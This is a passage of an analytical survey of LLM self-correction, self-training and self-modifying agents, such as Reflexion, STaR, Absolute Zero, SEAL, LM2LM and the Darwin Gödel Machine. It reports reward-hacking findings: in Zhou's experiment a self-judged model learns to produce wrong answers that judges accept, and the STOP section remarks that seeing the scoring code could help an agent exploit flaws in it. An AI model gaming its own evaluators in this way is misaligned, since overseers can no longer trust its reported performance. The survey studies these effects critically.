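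In one ALFWorld game, the agent picked up the mug from the desk with the lamp, then went to another desk and tried and failed to switch on a lamp there. It recorded a lesson saying which desk had the lamp and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. Such a lesson is useless in another house, so Reflexion belongs with self-correction even though it has a memory.

Over twelve rounds of attempts, agents with lessons completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of ReAct agents without lessons. The comparison is fair because the ReAct agents could also restart after a failure, though they stopped improving after six or seven attempts. In WebShop, however, the lessons brought no clear gain, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts.

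For the Wikipedia questions, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only if it was wrong. GPT-4 was given the relevant passages in its prompt, and retrying with lessons raised its accuracy from 68% to 80%. Retrying without lessons fixed none of the failures. In a separate ablation, giving the agent lessons along with its previous attempt raised accuracy by 8 points more than giving it the previous attempt alone.

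On programming tasks, the model could check its work without being given correct answers. It wrote up to six tests of its own, and a computer ran them. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Weaker tests are a likely reason for the drop, since 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

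Shinn and colleagues then removed the tests and the lessons separately, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Lessons without tests | 52% |
| Tests without lessons | 60% |
| Tests and lessons | 68% |

Without tests, the agent had no signal to stop, so it kept editing and damaged programs that already worked. The result suggests that lessons and tests each help only when combined with the other, but each 8-point difference is only four problems.

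### Access to the correct answer

By late 2023, many researchers believed that models could find and repair their own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that some of the experiments supporting this belief used the correct answers to decide when to stop the self-correction loop. They repeated the loop with and without the correct answers. In each of the two rounds without them, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again.

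| Test and model | First answer | Loop stops once the answer is correct | No access to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| School mathematics, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A loop that stops at the correct answer can never make a result worse, and it can help even an agent that learns nothing from its mistakes. The common-sense questions have five options each, so picking an untried option at random after each wrong answer would, on average, correct half of GPT-3.5's errors in two rounds and raise its score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Most of the gain in the table could therefore come from eliminating wrong options.

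Without that help, the model had to judge its own answers, and it judged them poorly. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Rewording the request for feedback did not solve the problem.

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes Self-Refine as a way to use more computation on an answer. A simpler way is to sample several answers independently and take the most common. Huang and colleagues also compared this majority vote with a debate among copies of GPT-3.5, using nine responses for each method. On the mathematics problems, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy and the majority vote reached 88.2%.

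A third problem was an unclear initial prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not make clear that all of them were required, but in the feedback step the model had to identify any that were missing. With this prompt, refinement raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first draft used 82% of the words, and refinement lowered this to 75%.

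Their conclusion is limited to reasoning. They accept that self-correction may work for style or safety, where a model can judge its output more reliably. Self-Refine's results are consistent with this, with large gains in conversation and almost none in mathematics. Reflexion's success on HumanEval is also consistent with their conclusion, because although the model wrote the tests, running them gave it information that it could not get by rereading its program.

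### Exact checkers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, the player must colour the points in a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, the player must find a series of legal moves that stacks blocks in a given way. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with obscure names for the moves and objects.

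GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In the loops with feedback, it had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier attempts. The checker was either GPT-4 itself or an exact program that reported the first error it found. In another version, GPT-4 answered the same prompt up to 15 times without feedback, and the exact program picked out a correct answer if there was one.

| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker with feedback | Exact checker, fresh attempts | Correct answers that GPT-4's own check rejects |
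|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97% |

The last column explains much of the damage. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and then produced worse ones. It accepted correct colourings slightly less often than wrong ones (4% against 7%), so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Self-correction helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4's checks were much better, so the claim that language models cannot self-correct is too broad even for GPT-4.

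Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Their results support this for three of the puzzles, where GPT-4 did at least as well with 25 fresh attempts as with the feedback loop. Fresh attempts also require less computation than a long conversation full of old failures. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time when told only that its plan was wrong, 87% when told the first faulty move, and 72% with 25 fresh attempts. Feedback can therefore help a great deal when it identifies a specific step that the model can repair.

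The benefit of fresh attempts depended on the exact checker. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, the results were about the same as for a single answer. Voting worked well in the mathematics experiment by Huang and colleagues, where the model was usually right, but it cannot help much on a puzzle for which most answers are wrong in different ways.

### The case for external verifiers

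Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that these failures are unsurprising. If a language model mostly retrieves something similar to its training text, the difficulty of searching for a solution is irrelevant, and the model may be as bad at checking solutions as at finding them. Optimism about self-correction rests on the assumption that checking is easier, which is true of many puzzles when a program searches for the solution.

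Their main evidence for retrieval is that GPT-4, given one worked example, solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems but only 4% after the renaming, which makes no difference to conventional planning software. They also reviewed reports of successful self-checking. Some involved tasks like essay writing, which have no formal standard for judging whether the criticism helped. In others, a simulator or the computer's operating system did the checking.

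In the proposed LLM-Modulo framework, a model suggests a plan, a set of external critics tests it, and the model uses their objections to try again. If the critics are exact, every plan they accept meets the conditions they check. The loop finds a plan only if the model eventually suggests a correct one.

Building the critics may take considerable work. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the problem description a critic needs and experts could correct it. The guarantee is also limited to what the description covers, just as the tests in the shop example did not cover every price format.

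Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to expect useful self-criticism unless developers train models on corrections as well as on correct data. Most of their evidence comes from models that mainly learned to answer directly, and newer training methods may already include such corrections.

### Errors in long tasks

Checking becomes more important as tasks get longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

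H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy per step and about 693 steps for one with 99.9%. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten errors at each step and never rejects correct work, and the agent repairs every error caught. The error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent could complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Its score on a benchmark of single-step tasks would rise by less than one percentage point.

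Real models did worse than the formula predicts from their accuracy on the first step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

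Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier wrong totals do not explain the drop. The growing length of the text might explain it, or the mistakes in the text might make further mistakes more likely.

To separate the effect of length from that of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. Pretraining is a plausible cause, because texts with many mistakes usually continue with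 more of them.

This is a concern for any harness that appends each failed attempt to the prompt. It may also help explain why fresh attempts did so well in the experiments by Stechly and colleagues. However, the false totals were not labelled as wrong, as failed attempts are in a self-correction loop. Restarting from a clean prompt with a short lesson from earlier attempts, as Reflexion does, should also reduce the model's exposure to old errors.

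### Models trained to reason at length

The earlier experiments on self-correction used models that answered at once or after brief reasoning. Since then, developers have trained "thinking" models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write much longer reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can include checks, discarded attempts and corrections. Training that rewards correct final answers also reinforces the corrections that led to them. In that sense, the models learn from corrections, as Kambhampati and colleagues had required, although an external verifier often still supplies the reward during training.

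Sinha and colleagues report that thinking models did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. These models could also carry out many more steps in a single turn than non-thinking models. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions, while R1, the thinking model based on it, managed over 100. GPT-5 exceeded 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432.

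These results weaken any claim that language models in general cannot recover from their errors. They also make the accuracy figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a poor guide to current agents. But R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in its training and in the amount of text it writes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Adding numbers is also much simpler than judging whether a finished program or plan is correct. Tests of thinking models need the three controls used by Huang and colleagues just as much: no access to the correct answers, a comparison method that uses the same amount of computation, and a complete first prompt.

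### Agents that carry the PDCA name

*SciEducator* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about scientific videos and can turn the material into an educational booklet. A planner and an evaluator lead the system through Deming's plan-do-study-act cycle, with separate sets of tools for planning, doing and studying. Because the system combines several agents with these tools, any advantage over a single model could come from the tools or the extra computation rather than the cycle.

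*A Plan-Do-Check-Act Framework for AI Code Generation*, Judy's article on the software site InfoQ, recommends a way for programmers to work with a coding agent. The programmer sets observable criteria for success. The agent analyses the existing code and splits a large feature into small pieces that it can test separately. For each piece, it writes a failing test and then the code to make it pass. Each piece is checked for completeness before the next one begins.

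The method also includes a daily five-to-ten-minute review in which the programmer and the agent look for better prompts and ways of working together. This review can change how later tasks proceed, so it is closer to the original meaning of "act" than anything in ReAct, Self-Refine or Reflexion, although it depends on a person.

JavaEdge, in *Can a PDCA Framework Unlock AI Code Generation's Full Potential?*, presents data comparing coding guided by plan-do-check-act (PDCA) with unstructured coding. Such a comparison changes many things at once, since a guided session has smaller tasks, tests that the agent has to pass and more attention from the programmer. Each of these could improve the code without the rest of the cycle. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes management methods derived from Japanese manufacturing, hosts a practice lab for a variant named "Prompt-Do-Check-Act",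 where users judge the outputs. The lab can teach people to use the loop, but it has no control group.

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of the four-step cycle. ReAct's ablation removes the reasoning, Reflexion's ablations remove the lessons or the tests, and the puzzle experiments change the checker and its feedback. To test the cycle, researchers would have to give every version of the agent the same model, tools, verifier and total computation. One version could make independent attempts, another could make attempts using the verifier's reports, and a third could run the full cycle. A fourth could add the written prediction that Moen and his co-authors include in the planning step.

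## Experiments in which models train on their own output

Unlike self-correction, self-training can produce gains that carry over to later tasks. What the model learns depends on how developers select the fine-tuning material. Researchers have tried selecting it using reference answers, the model's own judgment, the results of running a program, a test after each update and, most recently, another model's prediction of an experiment's outcome.

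### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

The basic method dates from *STaR* (2022), by Zelikman and colleagues. They had many questions with known answers but no worked solutions. After showing the model a few worked examples, they prompted it to reason through every question and kept each solution that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, they revealed the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the model on both groups of solutions and repeated the process. Revealing the answers allowed the model to learn from problems it could not yet solve.

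The method requires a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an early and small language model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions caused a different problem, because many solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. If a model reasons correctly on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, about 40 guesses will also be right, so about two-thirds of the solutions kept for training will contain bad reasoning. If guesses were right only 1% of the time, they would add less than one solution on average.

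*EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that training for accuracy alone also tends to harm calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One possible reason is that a model trained only on successes gets no examples in which doubt was appropriate. An agent that runs an extra check only when its confidence is low may then check too rarely.

ReST-EM, published by Singh and colleagues in 2023, has just two steps: sample answers from the current model, then fine-tune it on those that earn a reward. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, explain why this counts as reinforcement learning. To raise the expected reward, a training procedure can shift the weights in the direction

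average of r · ∇ log p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x, r is the reward, and ∇ log p(y|x) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes y more probable. If r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the failed attempts drop out of the average, and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the successes. This is simple and fairly stable, but it doesn't use any information from the failed attempts.

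### A model that grades its own answers

Many questions have no reference answer, so in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used the same model to write answers and to score them. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the model's current skill as a judge limits what such methods can achieve.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a loop of this kind against an answer key that the model never saw. The model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy near 21%. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to make the accepted answer in each pair more probable. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed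 at about 20%. These results come from three runs, tested on 1,319 questions.

The model gave about as many wrong answers as before, but they had become more convincing. They were shorter on average and tidy in form, with faulty arithmetic. Other judges also accepted more of them, although they had played no part in the training. One of the three runs gave these figures:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
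|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of the first three, all of whom must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Rewarding the model for satisfying the whole panel did not help. The panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had not used to compute the reward, went from 56% to 85%.

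A short formula shows which models are most exposed. If A is the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of right answers it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − A)·F − A·M

The difference cannot exceed 1 − A. At an accuracy of 21%, the limit is 79 points, and the observed difference was 73.5. When Zhou let the models reason, their accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the difference was only 9 to 13 points. A self-judging loop is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model does badly, which are also the tasks its developers most want it to improve on.

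A control experiment showed that the judge was the cause. It used the same data and training method, but the answer key rather than the judge decided which answers to prefer. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated.

Zhou also found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was grading. It accepted 1.2% of them, compared with 72% when the prompt told it to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, so it was far better than the handicapped model it was grading. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method suits tasks the judge can already do, and Zhou has so far applied it only where a program can compare two final answers or run the code.

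The inflation is also not inevitable. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

### Absolute Zero: setting and solving coding tasks

A computer can check many claims about a program by running it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks to train a model without human-written questions or answers. The same model sets and solves the tasks, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles together.

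Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. For a program that squares a number, the first kind of task gives the model the program and the input 3, and the model must predict the output, 9. The second gives it the program and the output 9, and it must supply an input. Both 3 and −3 pass, because the harness checks the answer by running the program on it. The third gives it a description and some input-output pairs, such as 2 and 4, and it must write the program, which the harness tests on pairs the model was not given.

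Before accepting a task, the harness runs the task's program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same output each time. It also rejects programs that use certain risky software packages. The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

For solving, the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For setting a task, the reward depends on r̄, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed:

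reward for setting = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. Then r̄ = 0.25, and the model earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for having set the task. Each successful attempt earns 1. Each failure earns 0 under the basic rule, but in training Zhao and colleagues give −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a format error. If all eight attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, the model would have earned nothing for setting the task.

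With eight attempts per task, the best strategy is to set tasks that the model solves about a quarter of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the expected reward for setting a task is 1 − q − (1 − q)⁸, which is highest when q is about 26%. Exactly one success in eight earns the highest reward, 0.875, but a very hard task usually produces no successes and so earns nothing.

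Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training tasks. Their main comparison was with models that had learned from human-written problems by similar reinforcement learning. The table gives the average scores of the two models trained with Absolute Zero, alongside the best-scoring rival for each starting model:

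| Starting model | Further training | Human-written problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
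| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points, but the two were trained from different starting models. When both methods started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, training on human-written problems beat Absolute Zero by 1.8 points. When both started from the coding version, Absolute Zero beat AceCoder by 6.1 points. Part of that larger margin comes from AceCoder's small gain in mathematics, since its training problems were all about code. The more surprising result is that Absolute Zero's self-set coding tasks improved mathematics by 11 to 15 points.

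The gains also depended on the starting model. They grew with size, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights to about 13 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, while an existing method that used human-written problems improved it by 4.5. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, because every starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

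In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to solve tasks but only prompted it to set them. The overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8, so training the model to set tasks, the part of this system closest to an improver, contributed just 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Variety mattered more, as the score fell to 43.8 when the prompt for new tasks no longer included earlier ones to differ from. Some of the Llama model's reasoning also worried the researchers, a concern relevant to the safety tests discussed later.

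### Self-play SWE-RL: making and repairing bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies the same idea to whole software projects, which are much closer to a software agent's daily work than predicting the output of a short function. The agent receives an isolated copy of a project, including its source code and required packages. It creates bugs and learns to repair them, and the bugs become more complex as training continues. People supply no bug reports or tests.

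In the shop's software, for example, such an agent might delete the rule that distinguishes a thousands separator from a decimal comma, then have to repair the broken program. Making a bug has an advantage over finding one because the earlier working version shows what the repair has to restore.

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of software repair. Scores rose steadily during training and stayed ahead of baselines trained on human data. The researchers describe these results as early, and they use "superintelligent" for what they hope the method will produce, not for the agents they trained. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about a risk peculiar to this design. An agent could become expert at the kinds of bug it tends to invent, but get little practice with the misunderstandings that lead people to write faulty code.

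### SEAL: writing one's own training data

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL, which trains a model to write material it can learn from. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage, and it wrote a list of implications, which they call a self-edit. They fine-tuned the model on the self-edit, then asked it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. For each passage, they used the self-edit that helped most as a training example in ReST-EM, so the model learned to write more self-edits like it. The reinforcement learning took two rounds, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage.

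| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Training on implications it had written itself helped, and two rounds of practice at writing them brought it level with or slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Each further round added less. Part of the improvement may come from longer, more detailed self-edits, since the trained model wrote more detailed ones and asking for longer ones also raised accuracy. However, reinforcement learning gave a similar additional gain when the prompt already asked for longer self-edits.

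A second experiment used visual puzzles from ARC, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. For each self-edit, the model chose from ready-made options, such as rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the puzzles when it was only given the examples in its prompt. Self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before the model was trained to write them and 72.5% afterward. Settings chosen by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had selected puzzles that those settings could solve. The evaluation covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each.

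SEAL comes close to recursive self-improvement because it uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write self-edits that improve the model. But the model that learns from the self-edits also changes during this training, so its gains may not come from better self-edits alone. A swap test could isolate the effect of the self-edits by fine-tuning copies of the original model on those written before and after the reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues mention a version with separate teacher and student models, which would make this test easy.

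Forgetting and slow reward calculations make SEAL hard to run continually. When the model absorbed a series of passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Calculating the reward requires a new fine-tuning run for every self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 self-edits for the passages would take four to six hours in sequence, even with small updates to a small model. People also have to supply questions and answers for every passage, although the model might eventually write its own.

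*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to change itself, including the software around the model. But its experiments with Qwen3-8B change only training data and settings, as SEAL's did, because the wider range of changes is very hard to construct and evaluate.

### LM2LM: learning from predicted gains

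The cost is prohibitive when each proposal is a way to train a language model from scratch. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes about 45 hours on a current graphics processor for a model with only 486 million weights. Reinforcement learning with 25,600 proposals would take more than a million processor hours and cost over $16 million.

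Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of these runs with predictions. Qwen3.8-27B proposes a change to a small model's architecture or training recipe. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then predicts how much the change will help, based on the results of real experiments in its prompt. The predicted gain, adjusted to favour varied and usable proposals, serves as the reward. GPT-6 Sol's weights stay fixed. At three points in the training, Lin and colleagues tested some of the proposals it rated most highly and added the measured results to its prompt. They used 200 real training runs in total, half of them from before the reinforcement learning began.

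The final test did not use predictions. Each proposer suggested four changes in each of 60 research situations taken from tasks outside the training set, and the researchers ran them all. The gains below are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
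| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on the past proposals that had worked, a filter like STaR's, gave an average of −22.95, much worse than no training. LM2LM also did best in 18 situations involving diffusion models, which generate text differently, and in a separate test on a model family that Lin and colleagues had excluded from its training.

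LM2LM's lead over GPT-6 Sol is less consistent than the averages suggest. When GPT-6 Sol had past results in its prompt, LM2LM made the better set of proposals in only 52% of the situations in the table, so most of its advantage must come from a minority of very large gains. Nearly two in five of LM2LM's proposals made the target model worse.

The experiment also shows that a predictor can become less accurate without corrections. In a version that kept only the first 100 results, GPT-6 Sol initially ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly, but by step 128 of the training it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance. It had overrated one change to the optimizer (the part of the training procedure that adjusts the weights) for a small model called NanoChat, and the share of NanoChat proposals with this change rose from 30% to 79%. In LM2LM, the first correction included real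 results for this change, and the share fell to 8%. LM2LM's predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at the end.

With the same number of real runs, LM2LM gained 17.06 on average when the researchers ran the proposals with the highest predictions and 10.84 when they picked proposals at random. It gained 14.76 when the predictor received 100 additional random results at the start and was not corrected later. Correcting the predictor therefore improved the outcome, but a fixed predictor with enough initial evidence also did well for the first 96 steps.

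The comparison between LM2LM and the untrained model is a swap test. Both models faced the same situations and made the same number of proposals, and their results were measured in real training runs. This is good evidence that training made LM2LM better at improving models. But it improved other, smaller models, and nobody used its proposals to build its successor. The knowledge behind the gain also came partly from outside LM2LM, through GPT-6 Sol and the 200 experiments.

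### New ability or more reliable ability

A higher score after self-training can mean two things. The model may solve problems that were previously beyond it, or it may solve more reliably those it already managed now and then. One way to separate the two is to allow many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

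1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% but lowers the other to zero. With a single attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but given enough attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more. The paper concluded that training had mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. *ProRL* (2025) revisited the question with much longer training on a wider range of problems. It reported that its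 trained model solved some problems that the original model failed at every attempt, which suggests that the earlier result was partly due to short training.

Both kinds of result are hard to interpret. With many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it, so a base model's success may not reflect any ability to solve the problem. Failure in every attempt may only mean that the chance of success was very small. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by checking the reasoning or by using tasks such as programming, where a thorough set of tests rejects nearly all guesses.

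Acikgoz and colleagues argue that self-training brings out knowledge already present in the weights. They call this process "sharpening", in which the model shifts probability towards answers it already favours by its own standards. This explains how a model can improve by training only on its own output, which gives it no new facts. It also fits their finding that practice examples written by a stronger model helped more than the model's own in complicated, context-heavy tasks.

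In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-4B answered 21% of the school mathematics questions correctly when its format suppressed reasoning, and 93% when it solved them as a judge. Training it to reason despite the format could therefore more than quadruple its score without giving it any new ability.

The tests of Absolute Zero gave each model one attempt at each problem, so they cannot show whether the untrained model would have matched the trained one if given many attempts. LM2LM provides slightly more evidence. Its trained model's average proposal gained 17.06, compared with 11.39 for the best of four from the untrained model, so the training did more than teach the model to pick the best of a few of its own proposals. A much larger sample from the untrained model might still have contained proposals as good.

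Sharpening alone is valuable, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten is far more useful than one that succeeds once in ten. But once the model reliably produces the best answers it could already reach, further rounds of training help only if they add something new, such as harder tasks, results from outside or, as in STaR, a hint.

Several loops slow down in this way. SEAL's later rounds brought little improvement, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng report a similar pattern for ECG-RSI, a system that revises its own data or training pipeline. Over three rounds, its error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when its scores fell on three of the seven.

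## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own instructions, memory and code

A model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. An agent built on that model can still improve through changes to its harness, which determines what text the model receives, which tools it can call and what happens to its output.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, list five parts of a harness that an agent can revise: the tools, the context supplied to the model, the memory, the skills (reusable instructions or programs) and the code that coordinates the rest. Changing these parts requires no training run, so an agent can do it even with commercial models whose weights are inaccessible. But such changes can only improve how the agent uses abilities the model already has.

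### Skills and lessons that carry over

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that played Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and make tools. GPT-4 wrote each new skill as a short program, and the harness saved the programs that worked. Later programs could call the saved ones, so the agent did not have to rediscover how to make a pickaxe. The agent could also use the saved programs for new tasks in another generated world. Unlike Reflexion's lessons about a particular house, a program for making a pickaxe works wherever the materials are available.

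*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, stores advice as text instead of code. The model attempts tasks, reflects on the results and adds what it has learned to a "playbook", which becomes part of its prompt. ACE edits individual entries because a model that rewrites a long text in full tends to shorten it and lose useful details. ACE can build the playbook before the agent goes into use or update it during use. Updating it during use lets the agent adapt to its actual work, but requires a reliable way to tell which tasks went well.

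ACE uses a fixed procedure for writing lessons. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise that procedure as well as the playbook. It reports higher accuracy than ACE on the practice tasks, with 4.8 times fewer attempts. This accuracy is a development score, so the comparison shows faster learning on those tasks but does not establish better performance on new ones.

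### STOP: an improver that improves itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), the improver is itself a short program. It takes another program and a function that scores programs, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is a program too, it can also take its own code as the input:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û measures the quality of the programs an improver produces on a set of other tasks. STOP therefore assumes that an improver good at improving ordinary programs will also be good at improving improvers.

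STOP's experiments include a swap test on held-out tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the self-improved improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model. The weaker models also wrote their own new improvers, which may have been worse. The result is direct evidence that an agent can improve its improver, and that this depends on the model's ability.

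The model proposed useful changes less often when it received an English description of the scoring function instead of the function's code. Seeing exactly how scoring works helps an agent raise its score, but could also help it find flaws in the scoring.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with coding tests. They started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The same agent solved the test problems and edited its own code, while the weights of the underlying models stayed fixed. Each iteration had four steps:

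1. The harness chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents are more likely to be parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself. It then edits a copy of its code to add that feature.
3. The harness tests the child on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, strong candidates attempt up to 200 tasks.
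4. The harness stores the child in the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

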